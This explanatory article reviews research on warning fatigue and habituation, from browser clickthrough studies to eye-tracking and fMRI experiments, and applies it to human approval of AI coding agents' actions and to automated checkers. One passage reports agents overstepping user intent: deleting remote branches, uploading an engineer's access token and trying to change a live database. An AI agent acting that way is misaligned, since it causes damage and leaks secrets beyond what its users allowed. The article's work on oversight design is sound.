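# What Research on Warning Fatigue Shows About Asking People to Approve AI Agent Actions

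## What are warnings, alarms and agent approval prompts, and what is habituation?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It reads files, runs commands and calls online services, then uses the results to choose its next step. Some of these actions can destroy data or expose secrets, so many agents stop and ask a person to allow or refuse an action before taking it. This request is called an approval prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. The safeguard depends on the person reading the request. Researchers have studied for decades how people respond to systems that interrupt them often, usually without good reason, mainly in web browsers, hospitals and cockpits.

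### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. Over the next few minutes, the agent asks to read a configuration file outside the project folder, run the tests, install a package and delete a directory called `build`. All four requests appear in the same kind of box with nearly the same answer choices, but their risks differ. Installing a package can run code written by strangers. Deleting `build` is harmless if the directory holds only files that the developer's tools can regenerate, but it could destroy a colleague's only copy of something stored there.

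The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, shows such a box. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer has up to four answers:

- **Yes** runs the command once.
- **Yes, and don't ask again** runs it and saves a rule, so that matching commands later run with no prompt.
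- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** runs it and hands most later reviews to an automated checker.
- **No** blocks the command. If the developer types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working; without a reason, the agent normally stops and waits.

The second answer affects the most future actions. Anthropic makes the saved rule for shell commands permanent within the project, whereas permission to edit files expires when the session ends. The rule for the test command is `npm test *`, where the star stands for any text, so one click can approve many different commands.

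The agent itself writes the short description. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes the agent's own text, including these descriptions, from the automated checker's input so that the text cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. A human reviewer still sees the description above a command that may be much harder to read.

The same article lists mistakes from an internal log. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

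How often a person faces a prompt depends on which actions the designers decide need approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit files and run commands freely. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before using the network or editing files outside that area. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

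Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user approving each one. Manual mode is still available, and Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default.

### Warnings, alarms and approval prompts

Most of the older research concerns two other kinds of alert. A warning interrupts something the user is doing. For example, when a person opens a web page and the browser detects signs of fraud, it blocks the page with a message, and the person can turn back or click past it. The person chose the action and knows the reason for it. The clickthrough rate is the share of warnings that users click past. Its complement is the adherence rate, which *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes as the rate at which users choose the safer option.

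An alarm reports a condition in a patient or a machine, such as a falling oxygen level or an overheating engine. Nobody has proposed an action, and the condition continues whether or not anyone responds. Ignoring an alarm therefore means doing nothing, and the harm comes from failing to respond.

An approval prompt halts an action, as a browser warning does, but the agent proposed the action, and the person may never have thought of the command before it appeared. If the person walks away, the command doesn't run, so the work stalls but no damage follows. The danger is that someone will approve the command without looking at it. A developer who tunes out approval prompts still presses a key to approve each one, whereas a nurse who tunes out an alarm does nothing, so a figure for ignored alarms does not translate directly into a figure for careless approvals.

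A hit is an alert raised when danger is present, a miss is a danger with no alert, and a false alarm is an alert with no danger behind it. The base rate is the share of monitored events that are dangerous. Suppose one agent action in a thousand is dangerous and the agent asks for approval of every action. There are no misses, but the person answers 999 needless prompts for each one that matters. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real danger, is then one in a thousand. A request to run a harmless command counts as a false alarm here because the reviewer has nothing to find, even though an approval prompt, unlike a smoke alarm, is not a claim that danger is present.

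Approval adds the person as a second detector, after the agent's rules. The rules may trigger a prompt for a dangerous action, and the person may still allow it. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or program, refuses.

### Five causes of a careless click

A developer may approve the deletion of `build` without checking for several reasons, which discussions of agents often merge. Trębacz and colleagues, for instance, attribute uninformed approvals to "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". These causes need different remedies, because a plainer description may help someone who doesn't understand the command but do nothing for someone who no longer looks at it.

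**Habituation** is the weakening of a person's response to a stimulus because it is repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. Each time the warning reappears, the brain compares the screen with that model, automatically and without awareness. If the two match, the brain weakens its response and relies on the model. Attention partly recovers after a rest, and changing the warning's appearance can revive it. Researchers can observe the decline directly as fewer eye fixations on the warning and weaker activity in the brain's visual areas.

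Habituation is widespread among animals. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists its standard signs, two of which bear on approval prompts. Responses decline faster, though less lastingly, when repetitions are closely spaced, and they decline sooner when the stimulus is weak. An agent that shows the same unobtrusive approval prompt many times an hour meets both conditions for a fast decline.

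Tired eyes or muscles can also slow a response, so an experiment has to rule them out. Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 online participants sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, and dismiss a routine notification after each picture. Some saw a security message after the first picture, before any notification, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notifications. Another group saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. General tiredness would have changed the response to the duck as well. The researchers concluded that fatigue did not explain the weaker response to the security messages, and that the effect depended on how closely a message resembled the notification.

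This carry-over is called generalization of habituation. A person who has habituated to one stimulus also responds less to another that resembles it, even one they have never seen before. A later article under the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds that this may happen even when the person can consciously tell the two apart. A developer may therefore pay little attention to an agent's first request to delete something because it looks like the hundred requests to run tests that came before it.

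**Habit** differs from habituation, which concerns attention rather than action. In their appendix, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues quote a definition of habits as "learned sequences of acts that have become automatic responses to specific cues". A habit forms through reward. When the developer presses Enter, the box disappears and the work resumes, and after enough repetitions the box alone triggers the key press. Habituation needs neither an action nor a reward, so someone who only watched a colleague's screen all day could habituate to the prompts without forming a habit of approving them.

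The boundary is less sharp than this contrast suggests. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting where it arose, so it too sometimes involves a learned association. A developer might skim prompts in a familiar project but read the same prompts carefully in a new one.

**Learned distrust** follows from false alarms. The person notices the alert but gives it little weight because they remember that earlier ones were false. This distrust is a belief about how informative the alert is, and it can be accurate or too strong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes how people often underrate an imperfect aid, possibly because they expected it to be flawless.

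**Over-trust in automation** is the opposite problem, too much confidence in a machine. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* classes it as misuse, which means relying on automation without enough scepticism, as opposed to disuse, which means neglecting automation that would have helped. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition of automation bias as using a machine's cues in place of one's own search for information. Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should and so missing its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who worked without such software.

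**Failure to understand** can happen on the first prompt a person sees. The person reads the command but cannot tell what it will do. Expertise does not always help, because the text may leave out a fact needed to decide. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to delete all temporary files in a project, where the right answer depends on how the particular user works.

The table sets out an observation that would point to each cause.

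| Cause | What goes wrong | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The person looks less | Eye fixations fall with repetition, even in someone who never has to answer, and recover after a rest or a change of appearance |
| Habit | The hand answers by itself | Wrong answers jump when "Yes" and "No" trade places |
| Learned distrust | The person discounts the alert | With the number of alerts held equal, responses weaken as the share of false ones grows |
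| Over-trust | The person relies on the agent | Checking falls as the agent's good record lengthens and returns after it makes a visible mistake |
| Failure to understand | The person cannot judge the content | Errors appear at the very first prompt and shrink with expertise or clearer text |

Few of the early studies of security warnings made such observations. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues list eleven earlier studies of habituation to warnings, and in seven of them the researchers inferred habituation from what users did or said. In one of the seven, people ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions. The experimenters attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also interrupt a habit.

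Learned distrust and over-trust are especially hard to separate in approval prompts. After a hundred harmless requests in a row, a developer learns both that the prompts rarely matter and that the agent rarely errs, and either belief leads them to approve the next request. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the prompts and replacing the agent with an unfamiliar one, which should restore checking only in people who had been relying on the old agent's record.

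### The claim to be tested

Agent developers use the term "approval fatigue" for a decline in scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate. The term does not specify a cause, but it reflects a stronger claim that frequently asking people to approve individual actions trains them to approve without review.

The figures that companies cite for habituation come mostly from ordinary use. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97% and infers that many users click by reflex. By comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

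Neither figure is conclusive. If 97% of the requests were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97%. The comparison with plans is more suggestive because it shows that the same population of users is willing to refuse an agent. But the button for refusing a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and many users who press it probably want a better plan and see no danger in the first one.

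To test whether approval prompts train people to stop reviewing, researchers need to show requests known to be dangerous to people who have already answered different numbers of prompts, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. If prompts have this effect, people should catch a reasonably high share of the dangerous requests at first and a smaller share as they answer more prompts. If people catch few from the first prompt, that would suggest another cause, most likely that they could not judge the command or trusted the agent from the start.

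## How often do people click through browser security warnings?

Web browsers come close to providing the test that approval prompts need, because one kind of browser warning is almost always right. Google's Safe Browsing list contains sites that spread malicious software or trick visitors into giving away passwords. When a user tries to open a listed page, the browser shows a malware or phishing warning instead. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, treat the list's error rate as negligible, so a person who clicks past one of these warnings is nearly always heading into danger, and the ideal clickthrough rate is close to zero.

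Certificate warnings are much less reliable. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the site presents a certificate, a document in which a recognized authority vouches for the site's identity. An attacker who intercepts the connection normally cannot present a valid certificate, so the browser stops and warns the user. But the check also fails when a site's owner forgets to renew the certificate or misconfigures the server, or when a hotel's Wi-Fi login page intercepts the connection. The browser usually cannot distinguish these cases from an attack. Research cited by Akhawe and Felt found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off a false warning. Nobody knows how common real attacks are, but Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), believe that false alarms far outnumber them.

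### Laboratory studies

Researchers first measured clickthrough rates in the laboratory. In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings along the way. On their bank's site, 90% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, the rates were 95%, 60% and 100%. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample. On the bank's site, 80% clicked through in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7.

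In the second team's exit survey, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The team concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated the rates in both studies. Akhawe and Felt, who review this work, also describe a 2007 experiment that gives an idea of how much. Schechter and colleagues had 57 people log in to a bank's site, some with their own passwords and some playing a role with invented ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

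### 25 million warnings in ordinary use

Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by adding counters to Firefox and Chrome. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings in May and June 2013, among users who had agreed to share data with the browser's maker. The table gives the clickthrough rates they found.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

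The malware and phishing rates are the most informative because nearly all of those warnings were correct. People turned back from 77% to 93% of the dangerous pages, the browser equivalent of a catch rate. That is far better than security experts had expected from the laboratory studies. Chrome installations that showed any malware warning averaged fewer than three over about five weeks, so the result applies to accurate warnings that people seldom see.

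The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate varied because some well-known sites had loaded an advertisement or script from an address on the malware list. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, and visitors who trusted the site might not believe it. Firefox blocked the dangerous part and showed the rest of the page without asking the user.

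Technical skill didn't make people reliably safer. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People running Chrome's daily test version, which Google intends for advanced users, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings. However, Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warnings. Overall, these results give little reason to assume that software developers, who use coding agents most, will review agent actions unusually carefully.

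The certificate rates are harder to judge. Firefox's 33.0% comes from only 10,976 warnings in a pre-release version, compared with 16.7 million warnings for Chrome. Experts also disagree about what users should do when a certificate warning is false. Some want users to turn back anyway, so that site owners have a reason to fix their certificates, while others want the warning to help users recognize a false alarm and continue. If the second group is right, a high clickthrough rate could reflect good judgment.

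### Were people paying attention?

Akhawe and Felt looked for evidence that users paid attention to Chrome's certificate warnings, which named the specific error. The most common error, a certificate from an authority the browser did not recognize, accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. They clicked through 57.4% of the warnings for expired certificates. The difference suggests that some users read the warnings, unless the errors tend to occur on different kinds of site.

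The researchers reject that second explanation because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, which named the error only in a later confirmation box. Users confirmed between about 78% and 88% of exceptions in that box, whatever the error. This comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because everyone who reached the box had already clicked twice to get past the warning. Users who saw the box unticked the option to remember the exception permanently 21.3% of the time, which is a firmer sign of attention.

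Decision times suggest that users take less care. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked through the most common error fastest. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds when the certificate had the wrong name and 2.7 seconds when it had expired. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue.

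Fast clicking is also consistent with experience. Chrome at that time did not remember a user's decision, so a person who regularly visited a site with a faulty certificate saw the same warning each time. By the tenth visit they would need very little time to make a decision, which could still be sensible. Counters like these record how fast people click but not where they look, which is why later researchers turned to eye tracking and brain imaging.

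### Why Chrome's rate was twice as high

The number of clicks needed to get past a warning does not seem to explain the 37-point gap between the two browsers' clickthrough rates for certificate warnings. Firefox required three clicks for these warnings and Chrome only one. But for malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome's rates were still higher. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning and then carry it out, however many clicks it takes.

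A year later, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014). They copied Firefox's warning into Chrome and showed randomly chosen users the copy, Chrome's own warning or one of several variants, 130,754 times in total. The copy reduced the clickthrough rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. It required two clicks, but 98% of users who made the first also made the second. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning changed its rate by less than two percentage points. The researchers therefore thought the improvement probably came from the text, the layout and the choice of default button.

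The copied warning therefore accounted for 12 points of the 37-point gap. It lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, which contained technical details and made about 15% of users turn back. Adding that effect brings the total to about 20 points, or roughly half the gap. An extra step can have some effect if it gives people new information to consider, but a second click alone has almost no effect.

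Some of the rest of the gap came from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, and Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out of their rates. Firefox let users override nearly all warnings, including many on sites where they were probably more careful. The researchers estimate that this difference could explain up to 15 percentage points, if Chrome users would always have turned back on those sites.

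Firefox's click-through rate may also have been affected by its default of remembering exceptions permanently. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who encounters two sites with faulty certificates, turns back from the first, and visits the second nine times. She clicks through one of two warnings (50%) if the browser remembers her exception, but nine of ten (90%) if it warns her on every visit.

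- **Without memory**, the browser warns her ten times, once about the first site and nine times about the second. She clicks through nine of the ten warnings, a rate of 90%.
- **With memory**, the browser warns her twice, once about each site. She clicks through one of the two warnings, a rate of 50%.

She visits the same sites equally often in both cases. If she visited the second site *n* times, her click-through rate would be *n*/(*n* + 1) if the browser didn't remember her decision and one half if it did. Without memory, a frequent visitor's rate therefore approaches 100%, no matter how carefully she made the original decision.

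The same arithmetic applies to agents. A developer who allows a test command nine times and refuses one deletion has an approval rate of 90%. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" the first time, the other eight test prompts never appear, and the rate is 50%. Anthropic's figure of 97% therefore depends partly on how many users save rules. It would fall if more of them did, even if nobody read the prompts any more carefully.

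### Steering people to safety

Google next rewrote Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe the redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted users to understand the danger, or at least to turn back. They replaced technical terms with a heading that said the user's connection was not private, and lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also made the recommended choice the most visually attractive one, which they call opinionated design. The button back to safety was bright blue, and the option to proceed was a plain gray text link.

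Google's redesign of Chrome's security warning changed people's behavior much more than their understanding. In a controlled experiment, adherence to the warning rose from 31% to 58%, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*. After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. But in 7,537 responses to short surveys, comprehension of the new text remained low, as it did for other browsers' warnings.

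This approach suits warnings where wrongly turning back usually does less harm than wrongly continuing. Some certificate warnings signal real attacks, such as the Syrian telecom ministry's alleged interception of connections to Facebook, while a user who wrongly turns back loses only access to a page. An agent's approval prompt has no equally obvious safe default, because refusing most requests would stop useful work. A bright "No" button would lower the approval rate without helping users identify the dangerous command.

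### How long should a browser remember a decision?

Even with the redesigned warning, Chrome users turned back less often than Firefox users. Weinberger and Felt therefore tested the effect of how long Chrome kept an exception, meaning a user's decision to proceed past a warning. Their experiment recorded 1,614,542 certificate warnings and randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies. One kept an exception until the browser closed, as Chrome already did by then, and the others kept it for between one day and three months. The researchers waited three months for even the longest exceptions to expire, then collected data for 28 days.

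They measured adherence and what they call the regret rate, which is how often people who had clicked past a warning turned back when the same warning reappeared after the exception expired.

| How long Chrome remembered the exception | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
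| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Changing only how long the browser remembered a user's decision to ignore a warning raised adherence by 19 percentage points, nearly as much as the complete redesign had. Chrome's adherence could be higher or lower than Firefox's, depending on this policy.

The experiment does not establish that people took warnings more seriously when they saw fewer of them, though Weinberger and Felt hoped this would happen over time. Users clicked through 77 warnings for every 100 they heeded when Chrome remembered their exceptions for the shortest period, and 33 when it remembered them for the longest. The entire difference could come from Chrome no longer repeating the other 44 warnings, without anyone becoming more attentive. The experiment does show that Chrome could eliminate many interruptions whose outcome was predictable.

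After three months, about a quarter of the people who encountered a warning again reversed their earlier decision, which the researchers counted as regret. Some may have been distracted or no longer needed the site, as the researchers acknowledge, but others had probably made a mistake that the browser had been repeating for them. Weinberger and Felt would accept at most a five-point increase in regret, so they chose to have the browser remember decisions for one week. Google adopted that policy in September 2015, and across 9.3 million later warnings, adherence was 71.8% and regret was 18.2%.

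Chrome also began deleting an exception early if the user cleared the browsing history or if the site later presented a valid certificate. The second rule limits the damage when someone clicks through a warning during an attack on a public network and then reconnects from home. A coding agent that saves a permanent rule for a command has no comparable step for reconsidering it, even though the script the command runs may later change completely.

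Few users know how long their browser remembers an exception. Several months after the change, Weinberger and Felt interrupted people on their way to a web page with a survey that asked how long Chrome would keep one. 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know. A little over half in each country said they would prefer the browser to remember the decision only while they were using the site.

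### What users said about their choices

None of these experiments recorded why people clicked. Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings (*An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, 2018). People heeded or ignored the warnings for many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions, and they expected further progress to come from correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

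This is evidence against the view that people dismiss all warnings by reflex. It is weaker evidence about habituation, which people rarely notice in themselves and so would rarely give as a reason. Someone who barely looked at a warning may still give a sensible explanation when surveyed. The study also took place after browser makers had improved their warnings, so it cannot show how people would respond to older designs or more frequent interruptions.

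### A new warning, shown rarely

Google's latest large change to Chrome's warnings shows how much effort a company may put into keeping a warning rare. Chrome now asks for permission before connecting to sites that use no encryption, where an attacker on the network can read or alter what the user sees. It had long marked such sites "Not Secure" in the address bar, but DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that users can overlook this label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Asking first solves both problems, but Google could not do this for all users while unencrypted sites were common.

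According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of pages opened in Chrome that used encryption rose from 30% to 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020. Even then, a warning on every unencrypted page would have interrupted about one page visit in 50. Google reduced the number of warnings by exempting private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, and by not repeating the warning for sites a person visits regularly. In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

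Google made the warning the default for all Chrome users in October 2026, as planned, and DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed this on October 21. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95% of desktop users don't see the warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see it three or more times. Phone users see the warning even less often. These figures don't measure how often people click past it.

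The new warning also uses a more flexible time limit than the one-week rule for certificates. Permission for a site lasts as long as the person keeps visiting it and expires after two weeks without a visit, so a site someone uses every day causes only one interruption.

At the reported rate, an average desktop user would see the warning in about three weeks out of 52. Wang and colleagues estimated that a coding agent would show dozens of prompts during a single task. The browser studies are therefore encouraging about warnings that people see a few times a month or less, but they include almost no one who was interrupted as often as an agent's user.

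Certificate warnings may soon become more common for a while. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use a widespread type of cryptographic key, as part of the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners have a little over three months to replace the affected certificates. If they miss the deadline, visitors will see a full-page warning even though nobody has attacked the site.

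## How fast does attention to a repeated warning fall, and does it recover?

Attention to a warning begins to fall the second time a person sees it. It partly recovers overnight, and it falls more slowly if the warning's appearance keeps changing. Researchers have studied this by scanning volunteers' brains, tracking their eyes and asking them to dismiss the same dialog repeatedly. Browser counters are less useful here because they record clicks rather than attention, and most of the people they cover see few warnings.

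### Why the response weakens and returns

In the standard theory of habituation, the brain responds less to a warning that matches its stored model. Vance and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that each match makes the model more stable, which weakens the response further. If the warning looks different, the match fails and the response rises again, an effect called sensitization. If the person doesn't see the warning for a while, they partly forget it, so its next appearance matches the model less well and some of the response returns.

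Neuroscientists disagree about why the brain responds less to a repeated image. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes two explanations. One is that nerve cells need time to recover after responding. The other is that the brain predicts what it will see and responds less when the prediction is correct. In some experiments, people's expectations changed the size of the effect, which supports the second explanation, but both processes may contribute. If prediction matters most, attention should fall faster for a prompt that follows every command than for one that appears unexpectedly.

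### What scanners and eye trackers measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity. The signal is weaker in parts of the brain when a person sees the same image again, an effect called repetition suppression. An eye tracker counts fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on pictures they have seen before, even when they don't consciously recognize them.

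Neither instrument measures whether someone overlooked anything important. A weaker signal may mean only that the brain now recognizes the image with less effort. Vance and colleagues also point out that a person could look less at a familiar warning and still respond safely, having already decided what to do about it. Relying on an earlier decision works when the warning always means the same thing, but it is riskier with an approval prompt because the command can change while the box looks the same.

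### Within one session

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them repeated security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with later ones. The researchers also tested a polymorphic warning they had designed, which changes its appearance. It held attention better than an ordinary warning, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

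Kirwan and colleagues then tested whether people habituate to security warnings the same way they do to ordinary software. They showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel, six times each in random order. They showed another 20 screenshots only once, to check for general tiredness. Participants pressed a key to say whether each image was common in their experience.

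With repetition, the response fell steadily in 13 areas of the brain and rose in two. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of increasing mind-wandering, although they did not ask participants what they were thinking about. Three areas, including one linked to the anticipation of unpleasant events, responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to both declined at a similar rate. The brain apparently recognized the warnings as warnings but still habituated to them.

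### Over a working week

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with 100 images of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. Each image stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants rated how serious its content was.

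| Day | Average fixations per warning | Average time spent fixating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.35 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1 | 2.20 seconds |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.14 seconds |
| 4 | 7.7 | 2.11 seconds |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2.08 seconds |

*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) first reported this experiment. Eye tracking showed that fixations fell by 19% over the week and viewing time by 11%, a more modest drop in attention than the dramatic one the paper described. On the last day, people still looked at each warning for about two of its three seconds. But they had little else to look at and, unlike a person at a computer, could not click to dismiss the warning.

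The eye-tracking data also show roughly how much attention recovers overnight. Within a day, people lost about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning reappeared, or about three-quarters between the first showing and the fourth. By the next day they had regained 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half of what they had lost. The remaining loss, repeated over four nights, accounts for most of the decline in the table.

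Recovery may also weaken with time. The number of fixations regained overnight shrank over the week. The scans showed no steady decline in recovery, but recovery was significant on days two to four but not on day five.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third, from 0.31 fixations per repetition to 0.20. It did not increase overnight recovery.

These results come from 15 young adults who each saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a noisy machine, with nothing to accept or refuse. The results support the theory's account of attention, but researchers needed a different experiment to test whether people also make worse decisions.

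### Three weeks of installing apps

For that experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told participants that it had no connection with the research. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Others would let the app charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell the user's browsing data.

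The instructions told students to reject any app that asked for one of these four permissions, and everyone had to pass a quiz on them before starting. Students who reviewed too many such apps could lose their course credit. Every risky warning therefore had a clear correct response, so the adherence rate also shows how often students caught risky apps.

Of 134 students who began, 102 took part for long enough to be included. Each saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 in total, and 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission. One group always saw the same warning design, although the permissions listed in it changed. The other group saw 16 versions of the design, half of them animated.

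Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design rejected 55% and the group with the changing design rejected 76%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, but this estimate only just reached statistical significance.

This is one of the few experiments that measured how often people caught a known danger as the number of requests grew. The decline is striking because the students saw warnings less often than users of coding agents do. An agent that shows dozens of prompts per task could show someone 71 in an afternoon, with none of the nights and weekends that gave these students time to recover.

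Habituation may not explain the whole decline. No app ever did any harm, so students may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with the changing design remained much more careful. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, because students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 when the experiment ended.

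That reply explains the 21-point gap between the groups, which distrust alone could not have produced. It does not establish how much of the fixed group's 32-point decline came from habituation, because the other group's rate also fell, by 11 points. That smaller decline may have come from distrust, boredom with an assigned task, or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

### When only the text changes

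In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested much faster repetition. They asked online workers to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the dialog showed how many they had dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. After many repetitions, the "No" button became active and an instruction to press it replaced the counter. Only 14% of people using the ordinary dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

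The researchers also tested "attractors", design features meant to draw attention to the key text. Some only change how the text looks. Others block the "Yes" button until a delay has passed or the user has interacted with the text, such as by moving the mouse across it or retyping it. After repetition, highlighting the text in yellow and black made almost no difference, and 15% of users noticed the instruction immediately. The blocking designs raised that share to between 43% and 73%, and retyping worked best.

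Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it could not measure how much repetition had reduced their attention. A year later, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues from the same team, added that comparison by changing the text after one, three or 20 showings, or after 150 seconds of answering dialogs. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. It did not fall for the two designs that made people swipe across the text or retype it. People swiped faster with practice, but retyping remained slow.

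The task was highly artificial. Participants were told to work fast and the counter was useless to them, so it was sensible to ignore it. We therefore cannot use the 14% figure to predict how many dangerous commands a developer would notice.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) addressed part of this problem by putting money at stake for 1,236 people. Correct clicks earned a small bonus, and a wrong answer erased everything earned so far. Participants made fewer mistakes when they could lose money, and a larger bonus had a greater effect. They were slightly more careful for a while after their first loss. Repetition still affected performance, but these results suggest that people have some control over how much attention they give.

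Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had also tested their designs on people who saw them only once. They recruited workers to review online games, and 2,277 of them reached a dialog that offered to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. In some cases the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the software might be malicious. The table compares the results of these first encounters with those after repetition.

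| Design | Installed when the publisher was "Microsoft" | Installed when it was "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed changed text at once after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Key text highlighted | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then a delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe across the text | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

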